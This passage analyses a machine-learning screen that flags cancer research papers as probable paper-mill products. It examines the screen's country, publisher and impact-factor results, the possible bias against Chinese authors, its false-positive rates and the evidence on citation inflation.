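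The same process is well documented in Russia. Abalkina traces the sale of authorship there to new rules, introduced in 2011 and 2012, for evaluating research. A presidential decree set a target for Russia to produce 2.44% of the world's papers in the Web of Science index by 2015, and universities began to tie contracts, promotion and bonuses to publication. Companies selling authorship appeared in response.

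There is much less evidence for Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan. Abalkina cites earlier reports of mills operating in Iran and says that the Moscow company opened local offices as it expanded into the Middle East and China. More than 10% of the company's published papers had links to China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Wenxuecity (2025) reports that the researcher Agrawal compared 25 countries and found that retraction rates tended to rise fastest where the number of papers had grown most. Rewards for quantity could produce that pattern, but so could growth that outpaced training and supervision. None of this shows how many cancer researchers in the four countries bought papers, or whether promotion was the reason.

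Pressure to publish can't be the whole explanation, because American researchers face it too. Retraction Watch (2026) told a US congressional hearing that "publish or perish" had allowed paper mills to flourish, yet the model flagged only 2% of US papers. The details of publication requirements probably matter more. If people need a fixed number of papers, they can easily buy one, especially if nobody will read it. Meeting the requirement honestly is hardest for people whose jobs leave no time for research.

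### Comparison with retractions by country

China accounted for 68% of flagged papers and almost the same share of retracted cancer papers. In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, which also classified papers by the first author's country, 401 of 581 papers (69%) were from China. In *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*, 75 of 108 (69%) were.

China's overrepresentation extends beyond cancer research. In Oppenlaender's data, 65% of retractions but only 16.5% of publications had a Chinese affiliation, a factor of 3.9, compared with 3.6 among the flagged cancer papers. Mass retractions at Hindawi and the engineering publisher IEEE contribute heavily to the 3.9 factor. Without those two publishers, China would have about 44% of retractions and 15% of publications, a factor of 2.9 (calculated from the study's tables).

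This agreement supports the screen less than it appears to, because the model was trained on retracted papers, many of them from Chinese institutions. It would tend to reproduce those papers' distribution by country even if publishers had investigated Chinese authors more closely than others.

The United States accounted for 12% of the retracted nervous system tumour papers but only 4% of flagged papers. The retracted US papers had a median publication year of 2011, compared with 2019 for those from China, and 69% of them appeared before 2015. Many may involve errors or misconduct unrelated to paper mills, and the model was not trained to find such problems.

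China ranks lower by retraction rate, which accounts for the size of a country's output. Malay Mail (2024) reports the figures from a *Nature* analysis of all subjects.

| Country | Flagged share of cancer papers | Retractions per 10,000 papers, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 23.5 |
| Iran | 20% | outside the top six |
| Saudi Arabia | 16% | 30.0 |
| Egypt | 15% | 18.8 |
| Pakistan | 13% | 28.1 |
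| Malaysia | 13% | 17.2 |

Five of the six countries with the highest retraction rates are also on the QUT list. The exception is Russia, at 24.9, which Scancar and colleagues don't mention among the frequently flagged countries. RetractBASE also puts Saudi Arabia (4.8 retractions per 1,000 papers) and Pakistan (4.7) ahead of China (3.9).

The overlap suggests that the model alone does not explain the high flagged shares for Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia. But the retractions cover every field and every reason, including plagiarism and fake peer review, and their number depends on how hard publishers look. Even for China, journals retracted only 0.3% of papers published between 2014 and 2024, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP.

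Iran's second place has the least support from outside evidence. Of the 1,182 retracted mill papers, at most 13 came from outside China and India, apart from a few that Chinese authors wrote with American or German colleagues, so investigators had confirmed almost no Iranian mill papers by 2022. Iran had four of the 108 retracted radiation oncology papers. That share is slightly above its 2.6% of flagged papers, but four papers are too few to draw a conclusion from.

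Recent counts differ again, with India second only to China at 887 retractions in 2025, according to News Arena India's *Surge in retractions puts India's quality of research under lens* (2026). A personal blog, *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (2026), gives 922 for India, 1,824 for China, 490 for Iraq and 374 for Saudi Arabia. It also attributes 23% of the year's retractions to one computing journal, the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*. Because a single journal outside cancer research can account for that much of the total, a country's rank in one year is weak evidence about its cancer research.

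Iraq also illustrates a gap in the QUT ranking. The study's country chart covers only the 25 countries with the most flagged papers, so a country that publishes little cancer research could have a higher flagged share than Iran and still not appear.

### What Chinese authorities have done

Chinese authorities have tried to reduce the rewards for publishing and to punish people who buy papers. In 2020 they stopped cash rewards for papers and ended hiring and promotion based only on the number of publications, according to *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*. In June 2021 the National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals, set up a committee on research integrity. In 2022, 22 bodies, including the science ministry, issued common rules for investigating and punishing misconduct.

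The ministry described its current measures on 29 September 2026. It is leading a campaign to investigate papers retracted for misconduct and wants each branch of government to make such checks routine. Authorities are also acting against the companies, websites and online shops that sell papers. Officials consult a national database of serious offenders when they award grants and prizes or elect members of the national academies, National Business Daily reported.

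Funders can also take money back. On 28 August 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China announced penalties in its second batch of misconduct cases that year, according to 凤凰网's *国家自然科学基金委员会通报31起科研不端行为，多笔已拨资金被追回* (2026). One researcher in Jiangxi had bought and sold papers and data, among other offences. The foundation cancelled two grants, recovered the money and barred the researcher from applying for five years.

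The health commission publishes individual paper-mill cases in batches, with the fifth released on 30 July 2026 and the sixth on 5 November. The November notice has 12 cases, seven of them about cancer: two on breast cancer, two on lung cancer and one each on stomach, gallbladder and oesophageal cancer. In 11 of the 12, the corresponding or sole author worked at a hospital. Some authors had bought whole papers, while others had bought experimental data or paid a mill to write or submit the manuscript.

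The penalties target the career benefits that make a paper worth buying. For a 2017 breast cancer paper, the main author was barred from public research funding for ten years and from promotion for six, and had to return prize money. Two of the 12 papers never appeared in a journal, but their authors still received funding bans for buying the data.

Whether enforcement deters many buyers is less clear. Twelve cases are very few beside 177,907 flagged papers, even if a large share of those are genuine, and the public notice about the 2017 paper came nine years later. Seven of the ten published papers in the November batch appeared in 2022 or later, after the reforms to rewards and promotion, so some demand survived the reforms, but these cases don't show whether it shrank. The share of China's papers flagged each year would be a better guide, but the article's text doesn't give it.

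## Whether the model mistakes Chinese scientific writing for paper-mill writing

Most of the mill papers used to train the model came from Chinese institutions, and few of the controls did. The model could therefore tell the two groups apart by recognising Chinese authors' English, or subjects often studied in Chinese hospitals, without learning anything specific to paper mills. If so, it would also flag honest Chinese papers, and China's flagged share of 36% would partly reflect where the authors work.

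Some of the patterns the model relies on may be typical of a country's scientific writing instead of paper-mill writing. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, calling it a "residual risk", and accept that some of the signals in the text may come from regional writing styles or local research topics. According to extracts that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted, an editorial in *The BMJ* by Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina welcomed the study for showing that models trained on "recurrent linguistic and structural patterns" might detect mill papers on a large scale.

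### Safeguards in the choice of controls

To guard against this bias, the team included 101 Chinese papers from four elite journals and 600 highly cited Taiwanese papers among the 2,202 controls.

About 70% of the labelled papers went into training, so the training set had roughly 71 Chinese controls, 420 Taiwanese controls and 1,541 mill papers. The article's main text doesn't give the number of Chinese mill papers. If nine in ten mill papers were Chinese, roughly the proportion in the tests, the training set had some 1,390 of them. In that case, 95% of the Chinese papers in the training set were mill papers, compared with less than 10% of the papers from elsewhere. Any wording that hinted at the author's country would therefore have been a very useful clue to whether a paper came from a mill.

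The Taiwanese papers should have weakened that clue where it came from Mandarin. If Mandarin speakers favour a certain English construction, it would also have appeared in the genuine papers used to train the model. The Taiwanese papers would have less effect on clues that came from phrases circulating among hospital laboratories in mainland China, or from subjects popular there. Both groups of papers were also exceptional, and were probably edited more than papers in an average journal.

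### The small number of wrongly flagged controls

The team's first reply to the objection is that the model rarely flagged a control by mistake. It wrongly flagged 39 of the 3,375 controls in the two tests, or 1.2%. The rate was 4.4% (12 controls) in the internal test and 0.9% in the external one, both below the 9% that an accuracy of 91% might suggest.

We can learn very little about Chinese papers from these rates, though, because the tests included so few genuine ones. The internal test had 275 controls, of which only about 13 would have been Chinese if the random split kept the original proportions. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of genuine Chinese papers, it would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of those 13. The external controls came from the Nordic countries and the same four elite journals, so any Chinese papers among them were again in journals like *Cell*. Neither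 test measured how often the model flags a routine, honest paper from a Chinese hospital.

Scancar and colleagues say they would be concerned if any country were overrepresented among the wrongly flagged papers, but that 39 papers are too few to reveal general patterns. The article's text doesn't give the papers' countries.

The gap between the two tests suggests that the model may wrongly flag Taiwanese and Chinese papers more often. Both sets of controls drew on Nordic institutions and the four elite journals, but only the internal set had quotas of Taiwanese and Chinese papers, which made up about 88 of its 275 controls. If the model wrongly flagged 0.9% of the other 187, as it did in the external test, they would account for about two of the 12 mistakes. The other ten would have to come from the Taiwanese and Chinese papers, giving a false positive rate of about 12% for that group.

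This is an inference from the totals, and it assumes that the Nordic and elite-journal papers were equally easy to classify in both tests. The team pooled the two tests because the misclassified papers had similar characteristics, which is some evidence against the inference. But 433 of the 472 misclassified papers were missed mill papers, so the similarity may be weak evidence about the controls. Even if the 12% is right, the cause could be subject matter rather than language. A list of the 12 papers would show where they came from.

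### The Chinese papers among the misses

The second reply concerns the 433 mill papers that the model missed. Chinese papers made up 90% of them, compared with 47% of the validation data as a whole. Scancar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't systematically over-flag Chinese papers. If it were simply flagging Chinese English, it should have missed few Chinese mill papers.

As with the cancer types, the baseline is wrong because it includes the controls. If every mill paper and none of the controls had been Chinese, the Chinese share of the whole set would still have been only 50%, so a share of 47% means that nearly all the mill papers were Chinese.

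The exact proportion of mill papers that were Chinese depends on how many of the controls were Chinese, which the article's text doesn't give for the two tests combined. In the original set of 2,202 controls, it was about 5%. If the same share of the 3,375 test controls were Chinese, that would be about 170 papers, leaving roughly 3,000 Chinese papers among the 3,370 mill papers, or 89%. A model with the same miss rate for every country would then have missed about 386 Chinese papers out of its 433 misses, compared with the actual number of about 390.

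The external controls had no Chinese quota, so 5% could be too high or too low. The table uses the study's rounded percentages to show how the result changes with other values.

| Chinese share of controls | Chinese share of mill papers | Chinese mill papers missed | Other mill papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 12% | 22% |
| 5% | 89% | 13% | 12% |
| 10% | 84% | 14% | 8% |

If almost none of the controls were Chinese, the model missed mill papers from other countries nearly twice as often as Chinese ones, as expected if the objection is right. If 5% were Chinese, there is hardly any difference, and if 10% were, the model missed Chinese mill papers more often than others. The study reports a P value below 0.001 for the difference between 90% and 47%, but this only shows that the misses differ from a set that is half controls.

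Scancar and colleagues suggest that the model may have missed Chinese mill papers because its training data had too few examples of some kinds of mill text. That may still be why it misses mill papers in general, but once the baseline is corrected, Chinese papers may not be overrepresented among the misses.

Even a real excess would have been only indirect evidence, because the objection concerns honest Chinese papers that the model flags, and the misses are Chinese mill papers that it does not flag. A model could often make both mistakes. For instance, it could flag microRNA papers from Chinese hospitals whether or not they were genuine, and miss mill papers on other subjects.

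### Why national style can't be the whole explanation

It is hard to tell from the test papers alone whether the model detects paper-mill writing or Chinese scientific writing. If 5% of the controls were Chinese, flagging every Chinese paper would have caught 89% of the mill papers and classified 92% of all the papers correctly, close to the model's 93%.

The model left 319,765 Chinese papers unflagged, nearly two-thirds of those in the corpus, and flagged 83,338 papers from other countries, so it was not simply separating Chinese papers from the rest. It flagged 20% of papers from Iran and 15% from Egypt, where researchers have first languages other than Chinese. It also can't simply be flagging English written by non-native speakers, because its examples of genuine research included papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where most authors also write in a second language.

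In the tests, the model flagged about 87% of Chinese mill papers, compared with 36% of all Chinese papers in the corpus. If it were responding only to an English style that all Chinese authors share, the two rates would be about the same.

The model flagged 630 of the 873 papers with wrong gene sequences or doubtful cell lines, which also suggests that it wasn't simply flagging Chinese papers. The article's main text doesn't give these papers' countries, but even if all of them were Chinese, a model that flagged Chinese papers regardless of content would have flagged only about 310.

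Subject matter could explain much of both differences. Mill papers and papers with wrong sequences are both mostly about genes and cell lines, while China's output also includes surgery, imaging and nursing. These comparisons therefore rule out the possibility that the model detects only Chinese English, but it could still be detecting a kind of laboratory research that is common in China.

In the later study of molecular oncology journals, flagged papers had more citations but fewer readers, and they mostly cited one another. These patterns are evidence from outside the papers' text. According to 许, Barnett attributes them to customers paying for citations along with the paper.

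Nationality could produce part of this pattern. If Chinese authors cite one another more than they cite foreigners, and most flagged papers are Chinese, flagged papers will tend to cite other flagged papers even if all of them are genuine. Comparing flagged and unflagged Chinese papers from the same journal and year would remove most of this effect. If the flagged papers still had more citations and fewer readers, national style would be a poor explanation.

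The pressure on Chinese doctors to publish and the record of retractions also make a high rate of mill papers in China plausible, but neither is evidence that the rate is 36% rather than, say, 20%.

### What a partial bias would do to China's figures

Even a small bias in how the model scores Chinese papers could matter, though it would change the result only for papers already near the threshold for a flag.

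If phrases common among Chinese authors raise the model's scores, the bias would fall mainly on honest Chinese researchers who work on the same subjects as the mills. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and these phrases add 0.05 to an abstract's score. An honest microRNA abstract from a laboratory in Oslo scores 0.57, but the same study from a laboratory in Wuhan scores 0.62, and the model flags it. A Chinese survey of cancer nurses that scores 0.10 would stay unflagged even with the extra 0.05.

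The effect on the national figures depends on the false positive rate for genuine Chinese papers. The table applies the earlier correction formula to China's 177,907 flagged papers, assuming the model catches 87% of Chinese mill papers.

| False positive rate for genuine Chinese papers | Share of China's papers from mills | Flagged Chinese papers that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | about 3,000 (2%) |
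| 12% | 32% | about 41,000 (23%) |
| 20% | 24% | about 76,000 (43%) |
| 30% | 10% | about 134,000 (75%) |

The 12% is the false-positive rate inferred above for the Taiwanese and Chinese controls. At that rate, China would still have around 158,000 mill papers, and wrongly flagged Chinese papers would make up 16% of all the papers flagged in the study. At 20%, China's share of mill papers would be about the same as Iran's, assuming no false positives in Iran, so China might not rank first. If none of the flagged Chinese papers came from mills, the model's false-positive rate for Chinese papers would have to be 36%, about 30 times the rate for the controls as a whole.

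The false positive rate for ordinary Chinese papers could well be higher than 12%, since the Taiwanese controls were highly cited and the Chinese controls came from elite journals. It could also be lower, if the model had particular trouble with a few Taiwanese papers. The available tests don't narrow it down much further.

### A test that could measure the bias

The most direct test would be to check a random sample of Chinese papers from ordinary journals by hand and count how many of the genuine ones the model had flagged. The checkers shouldn't know which papers were flagged. They would also need to check papers from other countries on the same subjects, from the same years and from similar journals, because otherwise a difference between countries could just reflect what each country studies.

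The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If 40% of Chinese papers came from mills, a sample of 700 would contain about 420 genuine ones, enough to measure a false positive rate of 12% to within about three percentage points.

Checking whether papers are genuine is hard because a well-made fake can look sound. Suppose the model's true false positive rate is 1%, but the checkers mistake a fifth of the sample's 280 mill papers for genuine ones. The model would have flagged about 49 of those 56 papers. Adding about four genuine papers flagged by mistake gives 53 flags among 476 supposedly genuine papers, an apparent false positive rate of 11%. The error would be largest in the countries with the most mill papers, so a fair model could look biased against China.

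A careless check would therefore tend to exaggerate the bias. To avoid this, the checkers would have to go beyond the published text, for example by asking authors for their raw data and laboratory records, and by testing the gene sequences. Some papers would remain undecided, so researchers could give a range for the error rate by calculating it once with those papers counted as genuine and once with them counted as mill products.

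Scancar and colleagues make a similar proposal, that future work should manually verify a larger and more diverse set of Chinese publications, but their aim is to improve the training labels. If the verified papers were also used to test the model, some would have to be kept out of training.

Two quicker checks would give partial answers:

- The flagged share of Chinese papers in each year. The first reports of paper mills date from the 2010s, so a high share in 2002 would suggest that the model was reacting to something other than mills. A low share would be less informative, because the model may miss older mill papers from any country.
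- Scores before and after rewriting. An editor could put genuine Chinese abstracts into more idiomatic English without changing their content. If many of them dropped below the threshold, style would clearly matter. If the scores barely moved, the subject or the structure of the abstract would be the more likely cause.

Testing the model for bias against Chinese authors requires yearly figures for China, because the overall trend could hide a strong bias. The model flagged only about 1% of all papers in the early 2000s, but if China had produced 3% of cancer papers at that time, the model could have flagged a third of China's papers and still have flagged only 1% overall.

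### What outsiders can and can't check

The team hasn't released the trained model or its code because they want to keep both from people trying to evade detection. The concern is reasonable, since a mill with access to the model could reword each abstract until it passed. But other researchers therefore can't run the model on papers they choose, so only the team, or someone working with them, can do the rewriting check.

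Another group could do the manual check without the model, because Barnett will supply the PubMed identification numbers of the flagged papers on reasonable request. The group could draw a sample from the cancer papers in PubMed, examine them, and only then look up which ones are on the list. Combining the list with the affiliations in PubMed would also give the flagged share for China in each year.

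Other researchers could also build a similar model, because the retracted mill papers, the image experts' lists and PubMed are all public. They could include several hundred carefully checked papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals among the controls. If the new model still flagged about a third of China's papers, the choice of controls in the original study would matter much less. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the original model was biased or that the checks had missed some mill papers, and training on these as controls had made the new model miss others.

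The three journals testing the model don't tell authors when it flags a manuscript, to keep mills from adapting their templates. Human review limits the harm from a mistaken flag, but if the model is biased, honest Chinese authors will face extra scrutiny more often than others, without knowing that a flag was the reason.

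## Publishers, journals and impact factors

The model flagged 67% of Verduci Editore's cancer papers, the highest share that Scancar and colleagues report for any publisher. All of them appeared in one journal, the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley had far more flagged papers, but their shares were close to the corpus average.

| Publisher | Papers in the corpus | Flagged count | Flagged share | Share of all flagged papers |
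|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verduci Editore (one journal) | 4,199 | 2,834 | 67% | 1.1% |
| International Scientific Literature (one journal) | 2,776 | 1,261 | 45% | 0.5% |
| E-Century | 10,510 | 4,620 | 44% | 1.8% |
| Spandidos | 49,796 | 19,043 | 38% | 7.3% |
| Ivyspring | 10,069 | 3,065 | 30% | 1.2% |
| IOS Press | 10,302 | 3,079 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Springer Nature | not stated | 40,293 | around 10% | 15.4% |
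| Elsevier | not stated | 39,753 | around 10% | 15.2% |
| Wiley | not stated | 28,330 | around 10% | 10.8% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts. International Scientific Literature's one journal is *Medical Science Monitor*.

The six publishers with the highest shares of flagged papers produced 3% of the corpus and 13% of the flagged papers. Without them, the overall flagged share would fall only from 9.9% to 8.9%. The three largest publishers account for 41% of flagged papers, spread over more than 500 journals. They average at most about 217 flagged papers per journal over 26 years, compared with 2,834 in Verduci's one journal. Journals can vary widely around that average, so a few at a large publisher could have flagged shares as high as Verduci's.

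It isn't clear whether the large publishers did better than average. Scancar and colleagues say the model flagged 10% of these publishers' papers, which would mean they published about 41% of the corpus, matching their share of the flagged papers. Future Campus puts the flagged rate at around 8%, which would mean they published about half of the corpus and had fewer flagged papers than their size would suggest.

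The study's chart of publishers covers only the 25 with the most flagged papers, so a small publisher with 500 cancer papers would not appear on it even if all of them were flagged.

QUT said in its January press release, which SciTechDaily reprinted, that the problem affects thousands of journals. Thousands of journals very likely do have flagged papers, but they would even if no paper came from a mill. The average journal has 228 papers in the corpus. If all of them were genuine and the model wrongly flagged papers at the rate in the external test (0.9%), the journal would have an 86% chance of at least one flagged paper.

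### Why publishers' shares differ

A publisher's flagged share depends partly on where its authors work. The model flagged 36% of Chinese papers and 4% of all others. If those rates held at every publisher, Ivyspring and IOS Press would reach 30% only if more than 80% of their cancer papers came from China. The other four publishers at the top of the table have shares above 36%, which is more than those rates would produce even if every first author worked in China.

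Subject and date could account for the difference, because 36% is an average for Chinese papers of every kind since 1999. The model probably flagged a much higher proportion of Chinese microRNA papers from the late 2010s. If it flagged half of all Chinese laboratory papers and 5% of all other papers, regardless of journal, a publisher that got 90% of its papers from Chinese laboratories would have 45.5% of its papers flagged. A publisher that got 10% from them would have 9.5% flagged, even if both checked manuscripts equally carefully.

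Publishers with high shares may still be at fault. If mills concentrate on one kind of paper, a journal that specialises in it needs stricter checks than other journals. Scancar and colleagues also cite evidence that mills tend to return to journals that have already accepted their manuscripts, and that some may bribe editors or manipulate peer review. One lax editor could therefore attract many more fake papers to a journal.

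A fair comparison of publishers would use papers from the same country, on the same subject and from the same year. For instance, if the mix of papers fully explains the difference between Spandidos and Elsevier, the screen should flag a similar share of each publisher's Chinese gastric cancer papers from 2018. The article does not report such a comparison.

The training data may also have affected the ranking. Spandidos papers were common among the retracted examples and probably rare among the controls. The team removed journal-specific formatting from the abstracts, but this would not remove phrases that a publisher's copy editors favour. If Spandidos's editors use such phrases, the model may have learned to associate them with paper mills.

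Wiley's share of around 10% doesn't rule this out, even though Wiley was the most common publisher in the training data. Its retracted papers came mainly from Hindawi, and the model could have learned Hindawi's style without flagging papers in Wiley's other journals.

The model may also miss more mill papers at some publishers than at others. Rapamycin Press published 7% of the mill papers that the model missed in the two tests, but only 3% of all the test papers. That is about 30 missed papers out of roughly 200 test papers from this publisher. The model missed 15% of the publisher's mill papers if all 200 were mill papers, which is close to its overall miss rate of 13%, and about 30% if half were controls.

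Model errors are much less likely to explain the share of papers flagged at Verduci than at Spandidos. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 30% of genuine papers at both publishers, many times the rate in either test, and caught 87% of mill papers. About 66% of Verduci's cancer papers would still come from mills, but only 14% of Spandidos's. At a false positive rate of 10%, the figures would be 75% and 37%.

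Some evidence against these publishers doesn't depend on the model. Scancar and colleagues note that earlier studies found problematic papers at publishers with high shares of flagged papers, and that the Chinese government has described some of these publishers as "in conflict with academic rigour". Park and colleagues also found wrong gene sequences in Spandidos's *Oncology Reports*, and a publisher's house style can't cause such errors.

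### Journals with high impact factors

The impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent work. For 2022, the calculation is:

$$\text{impact factor} = \frac{\text{citations in 2022 to papers from 2020 and 2021}}{\text{number of papers published in 2020 and 2021}}$$

A journal that published 400 papers in 2020 and 2021, and received 2,800 citations to them in 2022, would have a 2022 impact factor of 7. 许 explains that in many countries, publishing in journals with high impact factors helps researchers get jobs and grants. That makes papers in these journals more valuable to a mill's customers, and Abalkina's work on the Moscow mill suggests that prices can depend directly on the impact factor.

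Scancar and colleagues looked separately at the 10% of journals in the corpus with the highest impact factor each year. The flagged share in these journals was low in the early 2000s but reached 11.7% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991 papers). If the overall share of 15.4% is also for 2022, the flagged share in all other journals was 16.2%, and the share in the top 10% was only a little over a quarter lower.

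The team re-ranked the journals every year, so part of the rise could come from changes in which journals were in the top decile. If a journal with many flagged papers replaced one with none, the top decile's flagged share would rise even if neither journal had published more flagged papers than before. Researchers could check for this by following the same journals from 1999 to 2024.

The impact factor needed to enter the top decile also rose, from 3 in 1999 to 7 in 2021. Scancar and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish may have caused both this increase and the spread of flagged papers. The evidence for a common cause is weak, because many things in publishing grew over those two decades. If researchers publish more papers and cite more sources in each, impact factors will tend to rise even without misconduct.

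About 38% of the controls came from four elite journals, so the model learned to treat the style of those journals as a sign of genuine research. This probably made it less likely to flag mill papers that imitate that style, and the true share of mill papers in the top decile could therefore be higher than 11.7%.

False positives could have the opposite effect in the rest of the top decile. The decile contained nearly 29,000 papers in 2022, and many must have come from journals much less selective than *Cell*. A genuine microRNA paper in a specialist cancer journal may look more like the retracted papers than like the controls.

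Among papers with wrong gene sequences, the model flagged 66% of those from *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*, compared with 75% of those from Park and colleagues' study. The model may be worse at recognising problem papers in prestigious journals, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Publishers have confirmed some mill papers in prestigious journals. In their abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Whamond and colleagues searched journals with an impact factor of at least 7 for cancer papers retracted as paper-mill products. They found such papers in eight journals. For comparison, they chose eight others that had kept a high impact factor for at least 20 years without a paper-mill retraction.

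Scancar and colleagues conclude that impact factors are a poor proxy for research quality, yet they chose many of their controls because the papers appeared in high-impact journals. The four elite journals are probably a safer source of controls than the top decile in general, and the team removed any paper with a concern on PubPeer. But an undetected mill paper among the controls would have trained the model to leave similar papers unflagged.

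### How flagged papers could raise a journal's impact factor

If mills arrange for papers to cite one another, flagged papers may raise the impact factors of the journals that publish them. In a study first posted as a preprint on 26 May 2026, Barnett's team examined this in 20 molecular oncology journals with high impact factors. The model flagged 4,085 of the 33,159 papers (12.3%). Every journal except *Nature Cancer* had at least one flagged paper.

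The screen flagged no papers in *Nature Cancer*, which is reassuring about that journal but provides little evidence about the model's error rate elsewhere. The journal published its first issue in 2020, so it contributed only four years of papers, and these are likely to resemble the elite-journal controls.

The study found that flagged papers received 50–100% more citations than unflagged ones. *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, a *Nature* newsletter item, gives only the top of that range, reporting that papers apparently from mills get double the citations of genuine articles. Both the flagged and unflagged groups probably contain some genuine papers and some from mills.

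Rediff describes about 4,000 papers with "fake citation patterns", but the model flagged them for their wording. Citation patterns differ between the flagged papers and the comparison group, but this doesn't show that anyone manipulated the citations of each flagged paper. QUT's announcement, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), is more cautious and calls the manipulation "likely".

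The difference in citations was largest in the first years after publication and then shrank, according to 许. An impact factor counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, so a mill that wanted to please customers or editors would have good reason to arrange citations quickly. A fashionable subject could produce the same pattern, because researchers cite papers on it heavily only for a short time.

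To estimate how flagged papers affected journals, the team created a two-year citation rate, which is similar to an impact factor. Flagged papers may have raised this rate by 10% to 21% each year for the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*.

A simple calculation shows how an increase of that size could arise. Let $s$ be the share of a journal's papers that the model flagged, and let $r$ be the number of citations that a flagged paper receives for each citation to an unflagged one. Compared with a journal that published only the unflagged papers, the average number of citations per paper rises by:

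$$\text{increase} = s \times (r - 1)$$

If flagged papers receive twice as many citations ($r = 2$), the increase equals the flagged share, so a rise of 10% to 21% would require 10% to 21% of the journal's papers to be flagged. If they receive 50% more ($r = 1.5$), 20% to 42% of its papers would have to be flagged. For a journal with the study's average flagged share of 12.3%, the increase would be 6% to 12%. The team may have calculated its estimate differently, for instance by removing every citation from a flagged paper.

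An increase of this size can change a journal's rank. A 21% increase would raise an impact factor of 6 to 7.3, above the 2021 threshold for the top decile. Some of the rise in the top decile's share of flagged papers could therefore come from flagged papers lifting their own journals into that decile.

Flagged papers clustered in the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* and *Molecular Cancer*. According to 许, they accounted for 57% of citations at the two journals. The Chinese wording suggests that flagged papers made these citations, but it could also mean that they received them. If flagged papers made the citations, they could also be raising the citation counts of genuine papers, making those papers look more influential without their authors having done anything wrong.

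On the second reading, the flagged share at the two journals would have to be very high. If flagged papers received twice as many citations as other papers on average, they would have to make up about 40% of a journal's output to receive 57% of its citations. If they received 50% more, they would have to make up about 47%.

### Adam Day's objection and Barnett's reply

Adam Day objected that false positives might have affected the citation results, and Barnett replied that the sample was large enough for the overall trends to hold.

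About 250 (6%) of the 4,085 flagged papers would be genuine at the error rate in the BMJ study's external test, or about 1,300 (32%) at the rate in its internal test. The real number of genuine papers could be higher, because the journals specialise in the molecular subjects that were common among the retracted papers used to train the screen.

The effect of these errors depends on which genuine papers the model flags. If those papers receive ordinary numbers of citations, they make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a third of the flagged papers are genuine and are cited as often as unflagged papers. The mill papers would then have to average 2.5 times as many citations as unflagged papers for the flagged group to average twice as many. In that case Barnett's reply is right, and the errors strengthen his conclusion.

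Day's objection is stronger if the model tends to flag genuine papers on popular subjects, because those papers would attract many citations for honest reasons. Comparing flagged and unflagged papers on the same subject, from the same journal and year, would show whether this explains the difference.

Other research fraud investigators found the result plausible. Rene Aquarius, of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, told reporters that they had long suspected mills of inflating citations and welcomed the confirmation.

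### How BMC and Clarivate have responded

BMC, part of Springer Nature, publishes both *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. BMC's publishing director, Selene Carey, said in response to the preprint that she was organising a review of its findings and that BMC would act where appropriate. She declined to comment during the review on whether suspect papers had inflated the journals' impact factors.

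If the review leads to retractions, a recent rule change should limit the papers' effect on impact factors. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that from 2025 Clarivate, which publishes the official impact factors, excludes citations to and from retracted articles. But retraction often takes years, and an impact factor covers only papers from the previous two years, so a journal may get most of the benefit from a suspect paper before it retracts the paper and the rule applies.

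Retraction doesn't stop researchers from citing a paper. Of 515 retracted papers on tumours of the brain and spinal cord, 462 (90%) received further citations after retraction, and 182 (35%) received more citations afterwards than before.

### The pilot in three journals

Screening manuscripts before publication would avoid many of these problems. Three journals are testing the QUT model in the online submission system, and staff examine flagged manuscripts more closely. People make the final decision and reject a manuscript only if this second check finds serious integrity problems.

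A flag is more useful when a larger share of a journal's submissions comes from mills. Live Science reported a range of 2% to 46%. At the internal test's error rates, 1,000 cancer manuscripts at the low end of that range would produce about 60 flags, 43 of them on genuine manuscripts, so staff would spend most of their checking time on honest authors. At the high end, there would be about 420 flags, of which only 24 would be mistakes.

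Manuscripts also haven't been copy-edited yet, unlike the published papers the team used for its tests, so their English may be less polished. Nobody has published the model's error rate on such text. If the model flags unpolished English more often, it would mainly burden authors who can't afford professional editing.

Even an accurate flag protects only the journal that uses the tool. Mills sometimes send the same manuscript to several journals at once, so a paper rejected by one of the three journals may already be under review elsewhere. Publishers could limit this by sharing information about suspect manuscripts.

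Scancar and colleagues say they collected no data during the pilot, so it can't yet show how often a flag is right. To find out, the journals would have to record the result of each check and examine some unflagged manuscripts in the same way. Checking only the flagged ones would reveal the false positives but not the mill papers the model missed.
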